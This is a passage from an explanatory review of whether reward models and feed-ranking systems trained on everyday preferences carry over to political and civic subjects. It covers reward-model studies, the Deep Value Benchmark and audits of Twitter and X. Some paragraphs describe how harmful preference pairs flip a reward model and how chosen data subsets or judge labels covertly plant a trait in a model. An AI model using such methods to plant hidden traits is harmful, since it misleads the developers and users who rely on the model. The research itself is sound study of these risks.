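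Puri and Prakash traced how 1,000 pairs could undo the effect of 26 million to the hidden state from which the model computes its score. Originally, the model scored the sound answer an average of 37 points above the harmful one, a lead that the Bradley–Terry formula treats as certainty. Politeness training alone cut that lead to 3 points, although it taught the model nothing about harm. Narrow training of any kind made the hidden states for sound and harmful answers point in nearly the same direction, shrinking the angle between them from about 28 degrees to 4. The harmful pairs then needed to shift them by only a few degrees to reverse the order. After 10 of the 63 training steps on medical pairs, the sound answer's lead had already collapsed, but the harmful answer won only 8% of comparisons. By the end, the harmful answer led by an average of 2.6 points, which the formula converts to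 a 93% chance of being preferred.

The spread was weaker for subjects further from the training subject. Puri and Prakash also wrote pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions that other researchers use to detect broadly harmful behaviour in chatbots. The medical version favoured the harmful answer in 17% of these pairs and the financial version in 37%. The rates were highest (69% and 90%) for a question about a husband, which is close to ordinary relationship advice. They were 1% and 18% for a question about being ruler of the world, the closest question to politics in the study.

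Helpfulness transferred much less well between Le and colleagues' two datasets than a harmful criterion did from medicine to law, but the two studies tested different things. Le and colleagues' datasets came from different labellers with different standards. Puri and Prakash applied one rule, that the harmful answer wins, to every subject, so only the options changed. Their result suggests that a reward model can carry a criterion a long way into new subjects, and will do so whether or not the criterion is appropriate there. The entertainment model in the earlier worked example made this mistake when it judged news.

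There is some doubt about which criterion the model learned. Half the harmful answers recommended doing something dangerous and half recommended doing too little, so the model can't have simply learned to prefer action or caution. But the harmful answers also tended to be more reassuring, and the model may partly have learned to reward reassurance. The Deep Value Benchmark is designed to separate values from surface features like this. Language models wrote all the pairs in Puri and Prakash's study, and both reward models came from one laboratory. Puri and Prakash also did not train a chatbot on the altered scores, whereas other experiments have trained chatbots on user approval.

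### Political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, ran an early test of how reward models score political statements. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

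The researchers then trained new reward models to favour true statements over false ones. They used four collections of facts, including science questions and claims drawn from Wikipedia, and three sizes of language model. About 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others was political, and they removed the political material they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

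The lean varied widely by topic. Combining the paper's estimates for the three ordinary reward models shows that right-leaning statements about climate change scored 1.37 points lower than left-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements about taxation scored 0.13 points higher. Among the models trained on facts, right-leaning statements did worst on labour unions and best on the death penalty.

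Wording explains little of this lean. When Fulay and colleagues trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words, it showed a similar lean on just one of the four collections. They did not determine the cause. Part of the lean on a topic like climate change could arise because some political statements make factual claims, which a model trained to favour truth should score on their accuracy, but that would hardly explain a lean on labour unions.

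Brian Christian and colleagues concluded from controlled training experiments that reward models inherit value biases from the language models they are built on (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). If they are right, a reward model's politics may also come partly from the text used to pretrain its starting model, before any preference data was collected. To find out what the preference data added, a developer would have to train several different starting models on the same preference data and see which leanings they share.

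Fulay and colleagues did not ask people which statements they preferred, so the lean they measured is not necessarily an error. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared reward models with people, using 493 questions from Pew surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle had seven open reward models score every possible answer, converted the scores into probabilities, and measured how close these were to each group's answers.

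The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, which is unexpected if the models are left-leaning. They matched people with more extreme political views relatively badly. The rankings of party groups were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.83. Two of the models, UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, appear to be among the three in which Fulay and colleagues found a left-leaning bias.

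The two results can both be true, since choosing between two partisan slogans is a different task from answering a survey question about science or family life. Elle's measure, like the survey scores in *ALPHA*, also gives higher scores to models that spread their probability across the answers. If 60% of a group say yes to a question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% has a similarity of 0.65 to the group, while one that gives it 48% has a similarity of 0.88, even though it wrongly rates "no" as the more likely answer. Models with small gaps between their scores will therefore look close to any divided group and further from groups that mostly agree. That could explain some of the poor match with people at the political extremes. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's views did not improve the match.

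### Are questions about society harder than questions about entertainment?

If everyday preferences were a poor guide to civic subjects, one might expect reward models to do worse on those subjects. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison using 2,830 questions from real users, divided into art and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each question comes with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that ignored them, and a reward model passes if it scores the first one higher.

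| Model | Art and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Bradley–Terry model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

All 22 models in the study scored higher on society and culture than on entertainment, by an average of 4.8 points. These results give no sign that reward models do especially badly on social subjects.

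But the models didn't see any information about the user, so they could only succeed where the user's wishes overlapped with what most people want. Human checkers also rated the two answers to each question for general quality, on a scale from 1 to 5. On helpfulness, the answer that met the user's wishes beat the other by 0.67 points for society and culture, compared with 0.50 for entertainment, so the society pairs may have been easier to tell apart. Ma and colleagues also trained none of their models on entertainment alone. The last model in the table was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbot answers on any subject, so its 60.9% can't show how well a model trained only on entertainment would judge answers about society.

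## Do models learn the values behind people's choices or only surface features?

A model can rank options correctly without using the criterion people used. Puri and Prakash's reward models, for example, may have learned to score options by reassurance rather than harm. This matters for transfer because a value such as concern for animals can guide both shopping and voting, while a liking for certain packaging can guide only shopping.

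### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose a shopper nearly always buys cage-free eggs, which her shop sells in brown cartons, while eggs from caged hens come in white ones. She may care about the hens, or she may just like brown cartons. Her purchases fit both explanations equally well. If her state then votes on banning cages, we would expect her to support the ban if she cares about the hens, but we couldn't predict her vote from a liking for brown cartons.

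Welfare and packaging both vary here, unlike accuracy in the streaming example, but they always vary together. If the uncaged eggs score one unit higher on both, the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the sum of the two weights. A shopper who picks the uncaged eggs 95% of the time must have weights that add up to about 3, but her purchases don't determine how the 3 is divided. The division affects predictions once the shop swaps the cartons and the caged eggs have the better packaging.

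| Weight on welfare | Weight on packaging | Chance of buying uncaged eggs | Chance after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

How a trained model divides weight between features depends partly on how clearly each feature shows up in the data. Suppose the product descriptions only hint at how the hens live, so the recorded difference is 0.5 in welfare and 1 in packaging. If training starts from zero and changes the weights in small steps, the weight on packaging will always be twice the weight on welfare, even if the shopper cares only about the hens. When the uncaged eggs' lead reaches 3, the weights are 2.4 on packaging and 1.2 on welfare, and after the swap the model gives those eggs only a 14% chance of being chosen.

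### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test around this kind of swap. A language model reads about an invented user who repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants, always picking the one that combines value v₁ with surface feature s₁ over the one that combines v₂ with s₂. The test question then swaps the features, so one assistant has v₁ and s₂ and the other has v₂ and s₁. The model predicts which one the user would choose, and its score is the share of questions on which it picks the assistant with v₁.

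Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty, justice and not harming others. The other five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which here means concern for everyone's welfare. The researchers think of these values as what Frankfurt called second-order desires. The surface features are 20 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address.

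The choices take place in eight contexts: commerce, customer service, finance, productivity, communication, healthcare, law and education. The researchers took these from a list of AI assistant companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, keeping only uses aimed at consumers. They drew 50 combinations of values and features for each context, 400 in all. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 examples and one test question. Ten questions for each combination and number of examples gave 12,000 prompts per model.

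Three groups of American crowdworkers checked the materials:

- In the first group, 28 people judged whether pairs of options differed in deep values or in shallow preferences. For the features that the researchers kept, these judgments agreed with the intended classification 91% of the time, leaving out undecided answers.
- Another 20 people learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice. They picked the assistant with that value in 91% of 200 trials.
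- The last 21 people matched combinations of values and features to the written descriptions, and got 98% of 210 trials right.

### One item, step by step

One item, printed in full, is about legal work. It pairs the value of not harming others with frequent feedback, and the value of correcting past errors with feedback only when necessary.

The user makes the same kind of choice in all four of the item's examples. In one, the user picks an assistant that sends steady progress reports and plans legal tasks so that nobody comes to harm. The rejected assistant gets in touch only when it has to and reviews past decisions for mistakes.

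In the test question, the user needs an assistant to draft and review messages to a legal team. The assistant in option A tries to make sure the messages do no unintended harm and interrupts only when necessary. The assistant in option B looks for errors, fixes them and sends frequent, detailed feedback. Choosing A counts as following the value, and choosing B as following the surface feature.

Both predictions are reasonable. Someone who hires legal help might care a lot about hearing from it often. The two values are also hard to tell apart here, since another example describes the harm-avoiding assistant as one that avoids mistakes, which sounds much like correcting them.

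### Results for nine models

The models picked the option with the user's value in 30% of 104,725 answers, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate barely changed with the number of examples. It was 31% with the fewest and 30% with 20 or 40, as one would expect when every example has the same pairing. The rate also differed little between contexts, and was highest in commerce, healthcare and finance.

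Ashkinaze and colleagues tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 questions. In one, they told the model to predict from the user's underlying values and to put those values first when they conflicted with shallow preferences. In the other, they asked the model for a 50-word rationale before its answer.

| Model | Original prompt | Told to follow values | Asked for a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
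| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| All models | 30% | 33% | 25% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In three of the five comparisons within a family, the smaller model had the higher rate, and the gap was widest between the two versions of Llama. Explicit instructions raised the rate slightly, but every model stayed below 50%. Asking for a rationale lowered the rate, and the researchers noticed that the rationales often mentioned the surface features.

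### Is following the surface feature a mistake?

The 30% is not an accuracy score, because the user is invented and has no real choice to predict, and option B is consistent with all the examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that matches the user's value. They also did not give people the main task. If most people reading the legal item would also expect the user to want frequent feedback, the models were extrapolating much as people do.

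The explicit instructions partly answer this objection, because they told the models which kind of explanation to prefer and the rate still rose by only three points. The models could recognise values in the text. When told which value a user preferred, as in the second human check, they chose the matching option 95% of the time. They seem to have had trouble inferring that value from the user's choices alone.

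The way the items were written may have made the values harder to learn than necessary. A language model wrote them, under instructions not to name the values but with no such ban for the surface features. In the legal item, all eight options in the examples contain some form of the word "update", while only two of the four harm-avoiding options mention harm. The surface feature is therefore much easier to spot, like the cartons in the egg example. The differences between values fit this explanation. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, and they were more likely to follow values that they themselves rated as distinctive. An assistant that respects religious customs probably stands out more than one that avoids harm. The researchers describe the analysis of distinctiveness as exploratory.

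A bigger limitation for the question of transfer is that the models were not trained on these choices; they only read examples in a prompt. The benchmark measures what a language model assumes after a few dozen examples at most, which may differ from what a reward model learns from a million. Some evidence from trained models is consistent with the benchmark's results, though. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compared methods of training reward models on 200 to 2,000 choices, in tasks such as picking up and placing objects. Standard methods improved slightly with more data and then levelled off. The paper attributes this to extra examples reinforcing the models' reliance on irrelevant features. A method that also used stated reasons for the choices kept improving.

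The benchmark also doesn't test transfer between domains. A model reads about choices between legal assistants and predicts another choice between legal assistants, so the swap tests only one way that transfer from shopping to politics could fail. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one appears to have published results for models released in 2026. Many of those newer models reason at length before they answer, so a 50-word rationale from GPT-4o is weak evidence of how well they would do.

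### What real feedback data rewards

The researchers built the benchmark so that values and features always occur together. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what ordinary feedback contains, using seven datasets of choices between answers mostly written by chatbots. It excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

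Their method represents the meaning of each answer in a pair as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model names each feature from examples, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. These features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

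| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
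| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Community Alignment's raters probably marked down advice about sustainability because it was irrelevant, not because of their political views. Three quarters of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. A reward model could instead learn to mark down sustainability itself, and then give a low score to a good answer about climate policy. The researchers warn developers about this but did not test whether a trained model does it.

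They did show that a reward model learns another of these features. On Chatbot Arena, people often chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. A reward model trained on those votes got 8.9% of safety questions right on RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest raised its score to 46.2% without measurable harm to its other abilities.

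A preference model can learn mostly about style even when it is trained on conversations about values. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start such conversations. PRISM collected answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. A rater with firm views on abortion can't express them by choosing between a polite summary and a refusal. Community Alignment had one model write four answers that expressed different values, so the answers differed more in content.

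Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. A model trained on one of these datasets learns what suits that setting as well as what its raters value.

The named features are still only correlates of people's choices. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and about 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the rest. This is decent support for the method, but about 40% of the explanations matched none of the active features. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a component can predict comparisons well without corresponding to a stable value. It recommends testing such components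 on new questions and checking their labels with people.

### Do the raters' own opinions come along?

If British and Chilean raters judge everyday answers slightly differently, a model trained on one group's choices might also pick up that group's views on other subjects. Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford tested this in *do llms learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*. They took PRISM conversations that were not about values or controversies, with roughly 600 pairs of answers from raters in each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model (half a billion parameters) on each country's choices, then compared the copies' answers with public opinion on 2,556 survey questions about subjects such as religion and the environment.

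This is quite close to a direct test of transfer, since the training choices were everyday ones and many of the survey questions were civic. It found no transfer. All four copies matched American and British opinion better (a similarity of about 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match) than Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The copy trained on British choices matched American opinion slightly better than the one trained on American choices did.

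The researchers also calculated each copy's home advantage, which is its similarity to its own country minus its average similarity to the other three. The advantage was about +0.02 for the American and British copies and negative for the other two, but none of the four figures was statistically reliable. Four identical copies would produce much the same pattern, because the original model was already closer to American and British opinion.

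The choices left slight traces in the copies' style. On 30 neutral prompts, 3 of 22 measures of style differed reliably between the American and British copies. The American copy used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. A classifier given all 22 measures told the two apart 52.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

A null result from such a small experiment can't rule out an effect. Six hundred pairs may be too few to shift opinions a model learned from its original training text. The researchers call their work preliminary, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected their write-up under its rule against AI-written posts.

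Experiments with AI judges have found that hidden preferences can spread through preference labels. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told a judge model that it loved a particular animal. A second copy of the same model, the student, wrote lists of numbers. For each prompt, the researchers labelled as "preferred" the list whose probability rose most when the judge had that instruction. After training on up to 30,000 of these pairs, the student was more likely to name that animal as its favourite, and reversing the labels had the opposite effect, though the results were weakest for pandas. These conditions are much more favourable to transfer than human ratings are, because the labels isolate the judge's quirk from everything else that affects its scores, whereas a human rater's choice reflects the whole answer.

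In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the judge's full score. They ran 48 versions of the experiment, varying the student, judge, kind of text and pair of animals, and the preference reliably transferred to the student in 17. The effects were small. A shift of the size they use as an example makes one animal's name about 7% more likely relative to the other's, and in several of the 17 the student's actual choice of animal didn't measurably change. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

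Human raters have even less in common with the student model than a judge from another model family does, so these experiments give little reason to expect a rater's politics to spread through meaningless details of the text. Someone who controls the data might still produce a similar effect deliberately. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a method for selecting subsets of ordinary preference datasets so that a model trained on them acquires a chosen trait, even though no single example reveals it.

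## Does engagement ranking show people the political content they want?

Social networks use one system to rank jokes, sport and politics, so they are a good place to test whether a system that learns from everyday reactions also picks the political posts people want to see. The system can do this only if people's reactions are good evidence of what they want.

### Impulsive and reflective preferences

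*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The host can't tell from the bowl whether the guest loved the chips or is hoping the host will put them out of reach.

In their model, someone scrolling through a feed has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the person scrolls to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to keep scrolling.

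At the start of a session, the reflective side is interested. Each post is worth v on average, and costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each post there is a probability q that the interest continues, so it lasts for 1/(1−q) posts on average. The person then wants to leave, but keeps scrolling until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive side. If each post has a probability p of appealing to it, that takes p/(1−p) extra posts on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives:

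Average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Average benefit = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

A person stays off the platform if the average benefit would be negative. The platform can measure the length of a session but not the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading their behaviour.

### Why more click data does not close the gap

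Suppose v is 4 and W is 1, so each post someone reads while still interested gives a net benefit of 3, and each post after that gives a net loss of 1. These two invented feeds differ only in p and q.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that interest continues after a post (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a post appeals to the impulsive side (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Posts read while interested | 5 | 2 |
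| Posts read after wanting to leave | 1 | 4 |
| Average session length | 6 | 6 |
| Average benefit | 14 | 2 |

The two feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, as well as the same average, because swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution. In both, 10% of sessions end after one post and 13% after two. A million more sessions would give the platform a more precise average, but it still couldn't tell which feed it was running. Asking a few hundred people whether they were glad they stayed would probably reveal which one it was. Real platforms record more than session length, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help.

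Trying to increase engagement can leave users worse off. A feed with the same v, W and q as feed A, but with nothing that appeals to the impulsive side, has an average session of 5 posts and a benefit of 15. If the platform makes its posts more compulsive, sessions can lengthen to 20 posts, where the benefit is zero. If it makes them any more compulsive than that, the person quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

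But sessions also get longer when posts hold people's considered interest for longer, and then engagement is a good guide to what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such posts to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. So the same ranking method could serve people well on one subject and badly on another. We can't tell from the model whether political posts are more like chips or salad. The model also assumes that a person's real preferences are those of the reflective side, and someone who enjoys idle scrolling might disagree.

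### An audit of Twitter in February 2023

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that people said they wanted. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants could complete the survey up to four times between 11 and 27 February 2023, and completed 1,730 surveys in total.

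A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person, hiding them from view while collecting them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. The person then rated all these tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether it was about a political or social issue, what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

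The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance for the comparison between these two timelines. In an exploratory analysis, they also built a stated-preference timeline from the ten tweets each person rated highest among the roughly twenty shown to them.

Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. That difference is about 0.065 points, as if people had gone from wanting to being indifferent to 6 or 7 in every 100 political tweets.

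| | Most recent tweets | Algorithm's tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

People still wanted most of the political tweets that the algorithm chose. But it did worse than a chronological timeline, which a system built to personalise should easily beat.

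The overall figures include the political tweets, so they hide some of the contrast between political and non-political tweets. Other averages in the study imply that between a fifth and a quarter of the tweets were political. If so, the percentage of tweets people wanted minus the percentage they didn't want rose by roughly 6 points for non-political tweets and fell by 10 for political ones.

The algorithm's political tweets were also angrier. Readers saw anger in 62% of them, compared with 52% of the most recent political tweets. Hostility towards people on the opposing side appeared in 44%, compared with 37%. After reading the algorithm's tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers may misjudge a stranger's tone, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets. Its labels showed the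 same pattern, with a larger difference in anger.

### What ranking by stated preference changed

The next table compares both rankings with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| | Engagement ranking | Stated-preference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 | +0.21 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 |
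| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Reader's rating of political tweets | −0.18 | +0.79 |

The +0.79 is expected, since the researchers built the timeline from those ratings. They did not test whether a model could predict the ratings, which a platform would need to do for tweets nobody has rated.

Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 33% of political tweets in the stated-preference timeline, compared with 34% under engagement ranking. People also saw fewer tweets from the other side, and their feelings about opponents were not significantly better than with engagement ranking. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make feeds less hostile but more one-sided.

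The researchers subtracted half a point from any tweet that expressed hostility towards the opposing side, which was enough to break ties but never enough to put an unwanted tweet above a wanted one. This cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political tweets, and people rated the tweets just as highly. The change worked because most people had more than ten acceptable tweets, so the researchers could choose among them. However, the algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in this small pool. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

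### Other explanations for the low political ratings

Unfamiliar accounts may explain part of the result. Participants followed the accounts behind 57% of the tweets the algorithm selected, compared with 69% of the most recent tweets. If people mind a stranger's politics more than a stranger's jokes, this difference could have lowered the ratings of political tweets even if the algorithm judged all subjects equally well.

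Elon Musk's ownership of Twitter may have affected the ratings. His tweets appeared 1,387 times in the algorithm's timelines, roughly 8% of the total, and 151 times among the most recent tweets. The newsletter Platformer reported that same month that the company was artificially boosting his tweets, which he denied. If the company did boost them, and many participants disliked his political tweets, then some of the low ratings would be due to the company's decision rather than what the algorithm had learned from engagement.

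The sample was younger than Twitter's American users overall, and 77% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The results are nearly four years old, and the weight the ranking gives replies has since fallen sharply. The audit is good evidence about one engagement-based system at one time, but it doesn't show how people would rate the political posts X recommends now.

### Values and replies on X in 2024

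A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026), compared the values people hold with the values that posts express, instead of asking people to rate posts. It used data from September and October 2024 on 715 American users of X, recruited with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

Participants filled in a survey on Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which the Deep Value Benchmark also drew on. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from the algorithmically ranked "For You" feed. A language model trained on human judgments then labelled the values in each post. The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of reaching the "For You" feed, using only posts from followed accounts. This restriction avoids the problem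 of unfamiliar authors in the Twitter audit.

Finally, they calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of two lists. If someone ranks caring above tradition but the algorithm favours posts about tradition over posts about caring, that pair of values lowers the correlation.

People's values had an average correlation of +0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. Neither correlation is large. If the values followed bell curves, then with a correlation of −0.15 the algorithm would favour whichever of two randomly chosen values mattered less to the person about 55% of the time.

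The correlation between users' values and the values the algorithm amplified was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The results therefore support a gap between the parties more strongly than the claim that the algorithm works against both. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and conformity to rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Conservatives tend to rate tradition and conformity highly, so even an algorithm that treated every feed alike would match Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

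Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people choose which values they wanted more of and reordered their feeds to match. The new order had an average correlation of 0.06 with the engagement-based order, which suggests that engagement ranking is mostly unrelated to the values people ask for and doesn't consistently push down posts that express them.

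### Why replies may matter

To look for a cause, Epstein and colleagues recorded what people did on X over the following 24 hours. The table shows how closely the values in the posts people reacted to matched their own.

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Like | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | +0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but this wasn't true of their replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X's published 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts they disagree with, and the algorithm treats those replies as interest and shows them more such posts. Republicans may be less exposed to this because the most popular posts on X fit their values better.

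This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The analysis used 961 labelled reactions from 149 people. If 6.8% were replies, the reply figures are based on about 65 reactions. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the institute that partly funded the work, overstates the result by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper reports the opposite for likes and reposts.

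According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X did not respond to a request for comment. But Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote on X that it no longer favoured replies in this way. He said the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more rage bait, and that the prediction of replies contributed most to this. He said that in July 2026 it had therefore multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. He published no data for that figure, but his account supports the researchers' explanation because he describes the same loop from inside the company.

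### Should we trust what people say they want?

Economists have often preferred revealed preferences to stated ones, because people may answer surveys in ways that make them look good. Someone who enjoys political fights might tell a researcher they would rather not see them. Showing the tweets in random order doesn't remove this problem, because if the algorithm picks angrier tweets, people who want to seem civil will give low ratings to more of the tweets it picks.

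Both studies contain some evidence that people were not only trying to look good in their survey answers. Participants in the Twitter audit said they wanted plenty of tweets attacking their opponents, which they would be unlikely to say if they were just trying to seem civil. Almost anyone might claim to value caring, but the values that people reported to Epstein and colleagues also matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted, so the survey answers predicted what people did when they acted deliberately.

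Defenders of engagement ranking can also cite Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, however, people keep coming back as long as visiting is better than not visiting. Their return is evidence that the feed has some value, but not that its ranking is the best for them.

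A harder objection is that people can benefit from posts they don't want. A report on a famine may be unpleasant to read, and a good argument from the other side may be irritating, but both could leave a reader better informed. The audit measured only what people wanted to be shown, not what would inform them. Still, this objection doesn't favour engagement ranking, because the algorithm wasn't replacing welcome tweets with more informative ones. Reuters appeared 532 times among the most recent tweets and only 14 times among the algorithm's choices, and *The New York Times* fell from 529 to 135, although news outlets post often, which gives them an advantage in a chronological timeline.

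Some people may also reply to posts they oppose because they think someone should. They could want a feed full of opponents, even though it doesn't match their values. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around users' own values risk becoming echo chambers, and speculated that many people care about seeing a range of views.

Rating tweets one at a time can't capture a wish for a range of views. Someone might want a tweet from the other side if they had seen none, but not if they had already seen nine. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants judged a feed as a whole and considered the balance of perspectives in it.

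### How close is this to a test of transfer?

The Twitter audit is close to a direct test because the same people answered the same survey question about political and non-political tweets from the same system. Differences between people or in how the researchers measured preferences therefore can't easily explain why the algorithm did better than the chronological timeline on one kind of tweet and worse on the other. The Epstein study is less direct because its main results don't separate political posts from the rest.

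However, Twitter's algorithm had also been trained on millions of reactions to political tweets, so the test wasn't zero-shot. This makes the result more worrying in one way, because the usual remedy is to add data from the target domain, and the algorithm already had that data. If the problem is that a reply to a political tweet often means something other than "show me more", then more replies won't fix it. A model trained only on reactions to entertainment would have the same problem, and would also lack any data on political posts.

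The researchers also didn't record which tweets the participants would have clicked on, so we can't tell whether the algorithm correctly predicted reactions that people didn't endorse or predicted reactions to political tweets badly. The non-political tweets included hobbies, work and news from friends, so they weren't consumer choices in the ordinary sense, although about half of the participants said they used Twitter mainly for entertainment.

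People may be unhappy with the political tweets the algorithm selects because the tweets are angry rather than because they are political. The algorithm favoured angry tweets in general, and political tweets are angry more often than others. People might be just as unhappy with angry tweets about football, which would mean that the algorithm's problem is with angry tweets on any subject. Comparing ratings of equally angry political and non-political tweets would help to separate the two explanations.

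## What happened when platforms extended engagement ranking to news and politics?

Facebook is the best-documented case because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents in 2021. In early 2018 the company changed its ranking to encourage conversation between friends, and applied the same rule to posts from publishers and political parties. Over the next seven years it repeatedly changed how it applied that rule to political content.

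### Points for conversation

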